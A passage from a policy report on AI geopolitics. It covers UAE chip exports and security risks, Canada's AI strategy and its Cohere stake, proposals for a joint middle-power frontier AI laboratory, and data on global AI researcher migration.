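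Most of those researchers are foreign, as are most of the university's professors and students. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Several of Falcon's developers left in 2023 to found a company, Adaptive ML. High tax-free salaries help Emirati institutions replace such people, but few foreigners can become citizens, and a war gives them another reason to leave. The country's most useful research contribution to a foreign developer may be testing models in Arabic.

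### Ties to China

Before 2025, American officials feared that advanced chips in the UAE would end up helping China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. G42 promised to remove the equipment and sold its Chinese investments, including shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 and put its own president, Brad Smith, on G42's board.

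The UAE later agreed to cut AI ties with China in exchange for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But the state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, and the country's ports handle goods for much of Asia and Africa, which gives smugglers opportunities. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for smuggling. Chips installed on a guarded campus are easier to check than boxed chips in a warehouse, because a full GB300 system weighs more than a tonne and is hard to move unnoticed.

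Chinese companies could also use the chips without moving them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a second American rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts this. Exporters anywhere now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that rents companies based in China, or owned from there, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. If a data centre won't supply enough information about its customers, the law presumes the exporter knew the centre was over the limit. The rule also applies to the spare chips that India hopes to rent out.

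These controls make large-scale diversion from the UAE much harder than it was in 2023. But they depend on accurate customer records, and a Chinese developer could hide its identity by using a company registered elsewhere.

### Model weights under an authoritarian government

The UAE bans political parties, and its courts have jailed government critics. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother, is the national security adviser and also controls G42. He therefore has authority over both the intelligence services and G42's data centres, whereas in most countries an intelligence service would have to persuade or compel a data centre's owner to let it in.

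The government has used American expertise against its critics before. In an operation called Project Raven, former US intelligence employees helped it hack the phones and computers of activists and journalists. Three of the former intelligence employees, who had worked for the Emirati company DarkMatter, settled with American prosecutors in 2021.

An American operator can protect model weights in Abu Dhabi by restricting who enters the building and keeping the model encrypted even while it runs. It can also keep its newest models in the United States and serve only older ones from the Gulf. These measures would stop an ordinary thief, but they are less certain to stop a state that controls the land, the power supply and the staff's residence permits, and that has years to look for a weakness.

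American law leaves much of this decision to the developer. The November rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. BIS could still intervene with a letter, as it did against Anthropic in June. Training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi would put its weights there from the first day, so the campus is better suited to serving customers with models already on sale.

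Guarding the weights with encryption in OpenAI's data centre would not stop the government from using AI for surveillance. Under the July rule, its agencies, including the armed forces, can obtain chips directly and run open-weight models on them without an American operator monitoring them. The United States accepted this risk in exchange for investment and military cooperation.

### After the war with Iran

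The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which then fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Khazna's executive said the company's data centres kept running throughout.

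Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show the site. A former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned in October that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

The war also stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, as The National reported in June. The UAE's largest container port, Jebel Ali, lies inside the strait. Chips can arrive by air, but transformers and cooling equipment usually come by sea. Khazna avoided delays because it had already stored hundreds of pieces of equipment at the site. Later phases will need far more equipment, and if the route closed again, contractors would have to land it at ports outside the strait, such as Fujairah.

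Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE was rethinking the campus. The first phase will continue with more protection, but the UAE will probably spread the rest across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the specifics under review.

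Dispersal would make it harder for Iran to disable the whole project. It would also cost more, since every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and guards. As in India, chips spread across sites would be poorly suited to large training runs. Serving customers from several sites is easier, but a developer would have to secure its weights at each one.

Emirati users also need somewhere to move their work if a site fails. Amazon can shift customers to its data centres abroad, while a government that runs its own machines has fewer choices. It could use a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that remains under the owner's laws. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg this way, but EnterpriseAM found that no Gulf state had yet made such an arrangement.

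### Would refusal push the UAE towards China?

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defended the Gulf deals in 2025 by arguing that refusing these countries would drive them to Chinese suppliers. The UAE has resisted American conditions before. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted it to remove Huawei from its telecoms network. Its ambassador now says "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), but he said this after the United States had agreed to supply the chips.

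China could not easily have replaced American chips in the UAE. American officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese developers wanted most of them. Chinese open-weight models are a more realistic alternative to American technology, since the UAE could run them on chips it already owns. An American refusal to sell chips would therefore have delayed the campus and made Chinese models and cloud services more attractive.

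That is a reasonable case for selling the UAE chips under the current customer checks. It doesn't justify sending the newest weights there, because China has no equivalent to offer and the UAE can use American models over the internet. Emirati companies are already committing to those models. On 2 November the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's system to plan production and trade, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). The UAE still makes some choices of its own, and in September it signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for controls on frontier models.

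### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's access was initially equal to the UAE's but is now weaker. Its state-backed company Humain also received approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, but under a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Huawei has run a cloud service in the kingdom since 2023, and The National's June list of Pax Silica members did not include Saudi Arabia. However, the country could build data centres on its long Red Sea coast and receive equipment there without using the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar belongs to Pax Silica, and its sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, so for now it matters more as a source of capital than as a host. It has abundant gas for power stations, but its exports of that gas must pass through the strait, and another long closure would cut the income that pays for its investments.

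## Canada, Europe and the plans for a joint frontier laboratory

Canada used to take American goodwill for granted. Unlike the UAE, whose AI plans depend on that goodwill, it is now trying to rely on it less. The Canadian government is buying part of Cohere, the country's main model developer, and wants other democracies to build AI with it. Under the most detailed proposal, a joint laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years. By comparison, the European Union is trying to raise about €30 billion for its largest AI computing sites, and its members are still arguing about the budget.

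### Why Canada is looking beyond the United States

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy called AI for All on 4 June 2026, eight days before the American order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. Canada relies heavily on foreign companies for computing, cloud services and data storage, and Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us", according to the transcript in *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. His government will buy from Canadian firms first, work with like-minded allies where Canada can't build alone, and buy from abroad only when neither is possible.

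The Prime Minister of Canada lists twelve partners with which the government has signed agreements or joint statements since March 2025. The list includes the EU, Germany, Britain, India, Norway and the UAE, but not the United States. Canada and Germany have also started a Sovereign Technology Alliance to share research, talent, investment and infrastructure.

This is a sharp change for a country that sends most of its exports to the United States. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and said repeatedly that Canada should become the 51st state. He broke off trade talks in June over a Canadian tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax within days, but he broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement. Canadian ministers could reasonably conclude that concessions gained them little.

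Canada is still useful to American developers. It belongs to Five Eyes and has cheap, mostly clean electricity and a cold climate that reduces the cost of cooling data centres. But an American company can no longer assume that Ottawa will prefer its products. Other middle powers have more reason to trust Canada than they did in 2024, because it has fewer favours from Washington to lose. If relations with the United States suddenly improved, some of the new policy might not last.

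Canada's AI strategy contains about C$2.3 billion in spending, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. That includes C$700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The autumn budget added a pledge of 500 megawatts of AI computing for Canadian companies. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government could buy computing power and resell it, or financially back companies that build data centres, but he had not chosen between these methods. A shortage of electricity may also delay the 500 megawatts, since the Government of Canada acknowledges in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that little power is available today for large AI sites.

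### The public stake in Cohere

On 29 October Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about €1 billion) in Cohere. The investment is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, led by Germany's Schwarz Group, that values the company at nearly C$36 billion. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that a state-owned investment company will provide the money in stages that depend on milestones such as jobs and revenue.

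In return, Cohere promised to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and invest at least C$1.7 billion in computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. The government has not said what share of the company it will own. If it pays the same price as the other investors, the full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5%.

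Canada's 4.5% stake, which Solomon said gives it "a seat at the table", wouldn't normally be enough to stop a sale of Cohere. Canada is protected more by Cohere's promises and by Canadian foreign-investment law, which lets ministers block a takeover on security grounds. The government is keeping the commercial terms secret to protect its position in other negotiations, so outsiders don't know what happens if Cohere misses its targets. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports criticism of this secrecy and doubts about whether the state should pick winners at all.

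Cohere sells its Command models to companies and governments, which can run them on their own machines. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and runs on two data-centre chips. Researchers can download the weights, but commercial users need a licence. By the calculation used earlier for European models, Command A would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. That is several times the largest training sets developers have disclosed.

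The Canadian strategy nevertheless counts Cohere among the world's few frontier developers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. That may be true by valuation, but only narrowly. At the exchange rate in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), Cohere is worth about €22 billion, while Mistral was valued at more than €21 billion in September. Neither figure measures the quality of their models. Sean Mullin of the University of Toronto's Munk School, quoted in Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*, describes Cohere's role better. He does not expect it to replace the American giants but thinks Canada and Europe need options.

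Cohere is still exposed to American decisions because it depends on Nvidia's chips. Its investors include Nvidia and a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco. A government that wants to keep its data under Canadian law can benefit from using Cohere, but it should ask which chips the service runs on and how long the service could keep running without new ones.

### Testing, law and secrecy in Canada

Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024. The industry ministry leads it, and the National Research Council and the research charity CIFAR take part, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The new strategy gives the institute another C$50 million, about what Britain's institute receives in five months. The Canadian institute has published little on dangerous abilities in unreleased frontier models.

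The federal government now runs this institute while owning part of Cohere, whose models the institute may test. Cohere has also promised to keep working with the institute. A foreign buyer would have good reason to want a second assessment of a Cohere model, from Britain or Germany, and an American developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an institute run by a competitor's shareholder. Canada could reduce both concerns by making the institute independent of the ministry.

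Canadian law creates few obstacles for a partner. A general AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the government now plans narrower laws on privacy and online safety. But since 2024, federal funding bodies have tightened research security by refusing grants for sensitive work, including some AI research, if anyone on the project has ties to any of about a hundred listed foreign institutions, many of them Chinese military universities. A laboratory therefore has to check its staff before applying for federal money.

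Canada has officials with security clearances and secure systems because of Five Eyes, but in 2023 a jury convicted a former head of a police intelligence unit of leaking secrets to people under investigation. Canada would be a reasonable partner for sharing classified warnings about AI, and a safer place than most to hold model weights, provided the data centre passed an inspection.

### From a club to a laboratory

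Chatham House reports that Solomon, speaking there in October, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. At Davos in January, Carney had appealed more broadly for middle powers to cooperate. Neither speech settled what such a coalition would build.

ECFR proposes the least demanding version, a "capability club" led by the EU that could begin without a new laboratory or a treaty. Its members would do joint research, share computers and help poorer countries use AI. Europe would let other members use its planned gigafactories (very large AI computing sites) if they paid a reasonable share and shared their own computers in return. The club would leave regulation until later, because Japan, India and others prefer light rules.

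ECFR proposes that the members look for cheaper ways to reach the frontier, such as AI that models the physical world. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative with a similar aim in November 2025. If today's methods stop producing gains, a country with fewer chips but good researchers could benefit. Leicht thinks this is unlikely because, if such a method exists, a frontier developer with far more computing power would probably find it first.

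Other proposals use existing organisations as models, often CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. European states founded it in 1954 and share its costs roughly according to national income. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A frontier laboratory that published everything would have no secret weights, and its members would gain no advantage over anyone else. Governments that want AI to defend their networks would also struggle to accept a ban on military work.

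Airbus is a closer precedent for a joint laboratory. French and German companies started it in 1970 with government support, and Britain and Spain joined later. Governments advanced money for new aircraft and recovered it from sales. Each country also received factory work, which kept its politicians supportive of the project. Dividing the work would be harder for AI, since Airbus can ship wings from Wales to Toulouse but a training run works best with its chips in one place. Airbus also needed about three decades to overtake Boeing in yearly deliveries.

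Oxford University's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is more optimistic about the speed, estimating that Europe and other middle powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have, plan or could obtain. The estimate depends on governments giving one project priority on machines that their own scientists and companies already want to use.

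A rival design would include the United States. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 in which countries jointly owned communications satellites. The Five Eyes countries would found the project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest, receive a share of the returns and ban frontier training outside the project. This would solve the problem of getting American chips, but the US government would have to submit its own companies to an international body. A country that wants to develop AI without American permission would also gain little independence.

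### Anton Leicht's plan

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the most complete plan for a laboratory without the United States. He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, though he doubts they would reliably join. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate too.

He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and admits that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off.

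| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented or requisitioned computing until the new sites open | $25 billion |
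| Electricity and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Governments would pay most of this, because private investors in these countries could not take on such a risk. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, more than ten times Canada's 500-megawatt pledge. Leicht proposes spreading them among countries with spare power, such as Australia, the Nordic states, Spain and France.

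The participating states would own the laboratory, but its founders would run it like a private company. It would absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere but not their management structures, because Leicht thinks the best researchers regard the existing companies as failures. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the laboratory and defend it at home. The states could later sell part of their shares, as they might with Airbus.

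To discourage members from leaving, Leicht would make them irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. A state that pulled out early would also lose its shares. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below full members, without full voting rights.

These rules would protect money already paid better than money promised. A newly elected parliament could refuse to pay the next instalment, and it might lose little by giving up shares in a laboratory that had not yet produced a good model. The members would therefore need to pay a large sum into a common fund at the start, when they would have the least evidence that the project could work.

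If everything goes well, Leicht expects a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the new sites open, and a frontier model within about two years of the launch. The laboratory would then have to find customers, starting with member governments. Leicht accepts that the members might also have to push private companies to use its models.

### What Washington could do to stop it

The laboratory would need millions of American-designed chips to compete with American laboratories, and Washington could refuse export licences for them. Leicht also expects Washington to apply pressure on trade and security. It could also break up the coalition by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls.

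His main defence is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, members would withhold ASML's lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia would also have a reason to lobby for the project, since it depends on those supplies and likes having more customers.

The shield would be weak at first because the initial group Leicht expects would not include Japan and South Korea. It would rest mostly on ASML and its German suppliers, and a ban on lithography machines would take far longer to have an impact than a halt to chip deliveries. The Netherlands would bear much of the retaliation, so the other members would need to agree in advance how to compensate it.

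The United States could also slow the laboratory's programmers by limiting their access to American models. Frontier companies increasingly use their best models to write code and run experiments. Until a new laboratory had such models of its own, it would have to pay American competitors for access to theirs, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for this kind of work.

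### The money discussed in Dublin

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Afterwards, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven gigafactories and raising about €30 billion for them, and that it needed at least €500 billion in investment to achieve technological sovereignty. According to Report.az's *Costa* (2026), the €500 billion covers chip manufacturing and computing as well as advanced models. It is therefore not the price of one laboratory, although it is similar to Leicht's figure.

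Most of the €500 billion has no funding source yet. Even the €30 billion includes public and private money, and disputes over the EU's 2028–2034 budget are delaying the gigafactories, according to Arab 48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), which cites Le Monde and Reuters. The Commission has promised a financing proposal, and The Brussels Times reports that leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

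Europe's gigafactory money, €30 billion to be spent over several years, is about $33 billion at the exchange rate in Anews' *EU needs AI investments worth €500bn, von der Leyen says* (2026). That is less than 5% of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, according to the Financial Times. The comparison is a little unfair because the American companies also build for millions of ordinary cloud customers. But even the single laboratory in Leicht's plan would need about $125 billion a year, more than half of the EU's annual budget.

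The €30 billion may not be enough to fill the gigafactories with chips. ECFR describes sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips each, so seven full sites would hold 700,000. At Leicht's prices, $33 billion would pay for roughly 350,000 chips and the buildings to house them. If chips or construction were cheaper, the money would buy more chips, but probably not the 3 million he thinks a frontier laboratory needs.

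One full gigafactory could still train a much larger model than any Europe has produced so far, if one team could use the whole site for long enough. If each of its 100,000 chips did a quadrillion useful operations a second, the site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. That would not put Europe at the frontier, because frontier developers also use enormous amounts of computing on experiments.

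The Commission plans to share its AI gigafactories among many users. When von der Leyen announced the first four in February 2025, she compared the programme to CERN and promised access for all scientists and companies, according to Forsal's *W Unii powstaną cztery gigafabryki AI. Jest zapowiedź KE*. Sharing will help many start-ups, but it makes a long frontier training run harder to schedule. If European leaders want a joint laboratory, they will have to make other users wait.

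### The case against building

Leicht himself would prefer that middle powers buy access to frontier models, if the terms could be made secure. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said that American developers want close ties with established industries because those industries have money, data and supply chains. A middle power could offer these, along with electricity and quick building permits, in return for a contract that guarantees access. It would get a frontier model now instead of in several years.

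Several countries could bargain together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj takes up Judith Dada's idea of combining Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Another essay from Forethought proposes that middle powers insist on getting the same commercial terms as American companies. Japan and South Korea might find it easier to support a request for fair access than a rival laboratory, though both would still hesitate to threaten Washington.

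Buying from the United States works only if it keeps its commitments even when they become inconvenient. After the June order, a contract for ordinary commercial models looks much more reliable than one for the strongest cyber models.

A second option is to follow the frontier at a distance, by adapting Chinese open-weight models or supporting developers such as Mistral and Cohere. This costs far less than leading. It works as long as developers keep publishing weights and a model several months old is good enough. Leicht thinks this approach solves the wrong problem. If the United States withholds its best models, he argues, followers will no longer be able to study or copy them, and if it keeps selling them, a country should buy them instead.

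That choice is too stark, because the restrictions so far have been partial or temporary. An older model already running in a hospital or bank would have been very useful during the eighteen days without Fable 5. Following makes sense as insurance against interruptions, even if it can't protect a country that permanently loses access to the frontier.

The third option is to compete in deployment, which Brookings recommends for critical services. Many governments could also make easier gains at home. Only about 12% of Canadian businesses, for example, used AI in the year to mid-2025. This option depends on models remaining interchangeable enough for the companies using them to keep most of the profit. If one developer's model became so much better that every competing company needed it, the developer could charge enough to take more of that profit.

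The case for building a joint laboratory assumes the opposite, that the owner of the best model gains a decisive economic and military advantage. It also assumes that the United States won't reliably share that advantage but will still sell the chips a rival needs. Those last two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because the more valuable the US government considers frontier AI, the more reason it has to refuse to sell the chips. The laboratory would therefore have its best chance of buying them before American officials took it seriously, but European and Canadian voters would be least willing to pay for it then.

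### Cooperation on control

Some of the same countries already work together to limit the dangers of AI. On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier models. Under their proposal, companies would adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models reach dangerous abilities.

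Press counts of the signatories differ. The official text from the President of the Republic of Finland carries 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are:

- **European Union:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Other countries:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

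The call and its October follow-up meeting were about controlling AI, not building it. The text contains no promise of money, chips or staff for a laboratory. The list of signatories is also a poor guide to who might join one. Canada, Australia and the Commission, which Leicht's plan would need, signed. France did not, and a European laboratory would be hard to imagine without Mistral and French electricity. Britain, Japan and South Korea, which Leicht doubts would join, did not sign either.

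A joint laboratory could make the signatories' task harder. It would add another competitor to a race they consider dangerous, and governments that had spent hundreds of billions on a model would be reluctant to delay it after a bad test result. The governments could reduce this conflict of interest if, before the laboratory trained its first model, they gave outside testers the power to stop a release.

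## Where AI researchers are trained and where they go to work

Leicht's plan for a joint laboratory sets aside $65 billion for staff, partly to replace the shares they would lose by leaving their current employers. Most of those employers are American, but many of the researchers are foreign. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 17% of leading AI researchers in a 2019 sample took their first degree in Europe, but only 10% worked there. American universities had educated 20%, and American institutions employed 59%.

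### How to count researchers

Most studies of leading researchers start with NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Analysts look up where each author works now and where they earned their first degree, which is a rough guide to where they come from. The think tank MacroPolo, which has since closed, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist did the same for the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors.

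This method misses people who no longer publish, including many of the best researchers at the frontier companies. Chinese scientists may also have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS, according to The Economist, because universities promote people who do. The counts therefore probably understate the United States and, because of Google DeepMind, Britain. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) also note in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that many leading authors work for both a university and a company, so a count by employer can include one person twice.

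Employment records cover staff who don't publish. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) follows 1.6 million technical AI professionals, mostly through online profiles collected up to September 2025. It leaves out China because few people there use the profile sites. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) tracks more than 220 million skilled people up to December 2025. It counts anyone who lists at least one AI-related skill as AI talent. These skills include Apache Hadoop, a tool for handling large datasets, so the group includes many ordinary data engineers.

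The data firm Zeki uses a stricter definition and counts people outside China who have produced AI papers, patents, datasets or models. Visa records are more complete than any of these sources for people who need a visa, but they rarely show whether someone is good at AI. They also leave out moves that don't require a visa, such as a German moving to Paris or an Indian returning home.

### Where leading researchers work now

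The table combines The Economist's count of lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 with Zeki's figures, which Stanford HAI published. Zeki's net flows (arrivals minus departures) appear to be monthly averages, because each becomes a whole number when multiplied by twelve. The last column gives the yearly totals.

| Country | Lead authors who work there | Share of all lead authors | AI authors and inventors | Net gain or loss in 2025 |
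|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 244 | 4.2% | 5,960 | −21 |
| United Kingdom | 230 | 4.0% | 34,370 | +62 |
| Germany | 210 | 3.6% | 48,520 | −29 |
| Canada | 140 | 2.4% | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 103 | 1.8% | 18,820 | +1 |
| Japan | 76 | 1.3% | 6,280 | 0 |
| India | 28 | 0.5% | 50,460 | −203 |

China had 2,152 lead authors and the United States 1,810. The seven middle powers in the table together had 1,031, or 18% of the total, so even a laboratory that hired from all of them would have far fewer to choose from than an American laboratory. India ranks second in the world on Zeki's broad measure, but on lead authors it is tied for last in this table with the UAE, which has less than 1% of India's population.

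Half of the 2025 authors in The Economist's figures took their first degree in China and 12% in the United States, which leaves about 38% for all other countries. The Economist does not break this down for the seven countries considered here. Older figures are also incomplete. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that India and Canada had educated a smaller share of leading researchers in 2022 than in 2019. An article on IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI website, puts India's share at 12% in 2019. That figure probably covers a smaller, more elite group, because the same article puts the United States at 35%, compared with 20% in the full sample.

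Pal and colleagues instead measure the share of a country's AI workforce that earned a first degree there. In Germany, that share rose from 46% to 49.8% in a year. This suggests that German universities meet more of the country's need for AI workers than before, but it doesn't show how many of their graduates left the country.

The datasets differ most on France. According to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, Pal and colleagues' data show that France lost 45% of its AI researchers and engineers in a year, while Germany's number grew by 65%. Changes that large in one year are hard to believe, and according to the article, the method may explain some of them. In Zeki's data, France gained one person. But French visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025, so France has probably become less attractive to foreigners, though much more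 slowly than the 45% figure suggests.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that moves to the United States by people who research or develop AI have fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the latest year alone. But the chart behind this claim shows arrivals minus departures, so part of the drop could come from more people leaving. The United States still had a net gain of about 312 people in 2025, down from a peak of roughly 3,900 in 2022. Even the peak gain was small relative to a population of more than 220,000 AI authors and inventors.

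Pal and colleagues find that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. BCG finds that 12% fewer AI workers changed countries in 2025, but that the United States kept its share of those who did. These findings are compatible, since the United States can lose workers to Europe while gaining more from India.

### A hundred graduates of Indian universities

In 2022, according to MacroPolo, 20 percent of leading AI researchers who took their first degree in India worked there. Three years earlier, almost all such researchers worked abroad.

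Most of the 80 are probably in the United States, though MacroPolo's written findings do not give the number. In the 2019 sample of 675 researchers, 59% worked at American institutions, and 11% of those, or about 44 people, had first degrees from India. Europe employed only about 68 researchers from the sample, whatever their origin.

The rise from almost none to 20 is encouraging for India, though part of it may be due to graduates who could not get a visa. India still seems to have only a small group of top researchers, judging by The Economist's 28 lead authors.

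### Why researchers leave

Where researchers take their doctorate often determines where they settle. Pal and colleagues report that foreigners earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics. Around 90% of Chinese students who took a doctorate in the United States have historically stayed for the long term, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. During the four to six years of a doctorate, students meet future colleagues, work summers at American companies and often start families. A country with too few funded doctoral places therefore loses many of its best graduates at 22, before its companies can offer them a job.

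Pay also matters a great deal. The median software salary is about $12,000 a year in Karnataka, the Indian state that includes Bengaluru, and $131,450 in the United States. European salaries are much closer to American ones, but the largest American companies offer a few top researchers millions of dollars, which no European university can match.

Money alone would not bring researchers who want to train very large models back to India, because training them takes thousands of chips in one place and India's subsidised chips are scattered. Researchers also want to work with people who have already trained such models, and those people are concentrated in a few cities.

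China has shown that a country can keep or win back more of the researchers it trains. Of the NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree, about a third worked in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. The state offers returning scientists salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. But the main change is that Chinese laboratories now do work that researchers once had to go abroad for. Early-career researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours. Few middle powers could afford to build as many laboratories, so most will probably have to attract people to a few strong ones.

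### Who comes back, and what they bring

Sheehan and Zhuang traced the hundred researchers in the 2019 sample who came from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three worked elsewhere. Of those ten, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities.

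One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, including K3, which the British and American institutes tested. A single returning researcher can therefore matter more to a country than dozens of engineers who never left. But Yang is famous because he succeeded, and ten people are too few to show how often returning researchers succeed.

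Recent graduates are more willing to go home than people with established careers. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. Yet China no longer depends on returning researchers. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised American companies in January 2025, held a foreign degree.

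BCG counted about 132,000 highly skilled people arriving in India in 2025 and 357,000 leaving. Most of the arrivals came from countries with many Indian emigrants, so BCG concludes that they were mainly Indians returning home. These figures cover every profession, but people in AI also leave, and some return. Both founders of Sarvam, which makes India's best-known models, earned doctorates abroad, one in Zurich and one at Carnegie Mellon. Aravind Srinivas, a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, instead co-founded the AI search company Perplexity in San Francisco, where most of its jobs and profits will stay.

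Some founders never had to emigrate. Mistral's three founders worked for Google DeepMind and Meta in Paris before they started the company. An American laboratory in a middle power can train people who later build a local competitor. This gives France and Britain a reason to welcome such laboratories, even though their American owners decide what the laboratories do. India's many foreign-owned centres could also train future founders if more of them did research.

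Emigrants can also help their home countries from abroad by supervising students, writing papers with former colleagues or investing in start-ups. This works well for a professor at Stanford, but an OpenAI employee usually can't discuss unpublished methods outside the company. An order like the one in June could also bar foreign employees from the models they work on. As more of the best research becomes secret, a country gains less from citizens who work at American companies unless they come home.

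For India, the evidence that researchers leave permanently is stronger than the evidence that they return, at least among leading researchers. Europe loses a smaller share of its researchers and attracts more from abroad. A joint laboratory can try to recruit emigrants, but should not include them in its staffing plan until they have signed contracts.

### Visas, grants and security checks

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The US immigration agency said that October that people already in the country could extend their visas without paying the fee, although Pal and colleagues say it also covers extensions. The fee is small for a company that offers a researcher millions, but it might lead a university or a small start-up to hire someone else.

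The datasets above end too early to show the fee's effect. Pal and colleagues' data end in the month it was announced, and BCG's end three months later. The decline in foreign students began before the fee was announced. Pal and colleagues report that student arrivals in the summer of 2025 fell by 46% from India and 26% from China. Tighter student visa rules and longer waits are more likely causes than the fee.

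The administration has also cut or frozen up to $174 billion in federal grants, according to a tracking project cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026). Major American research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than a year before. This drop may matter more than the visa fee, because so many foreign researchers enter through these programmes. The government denies harming science and says it is ending waste.

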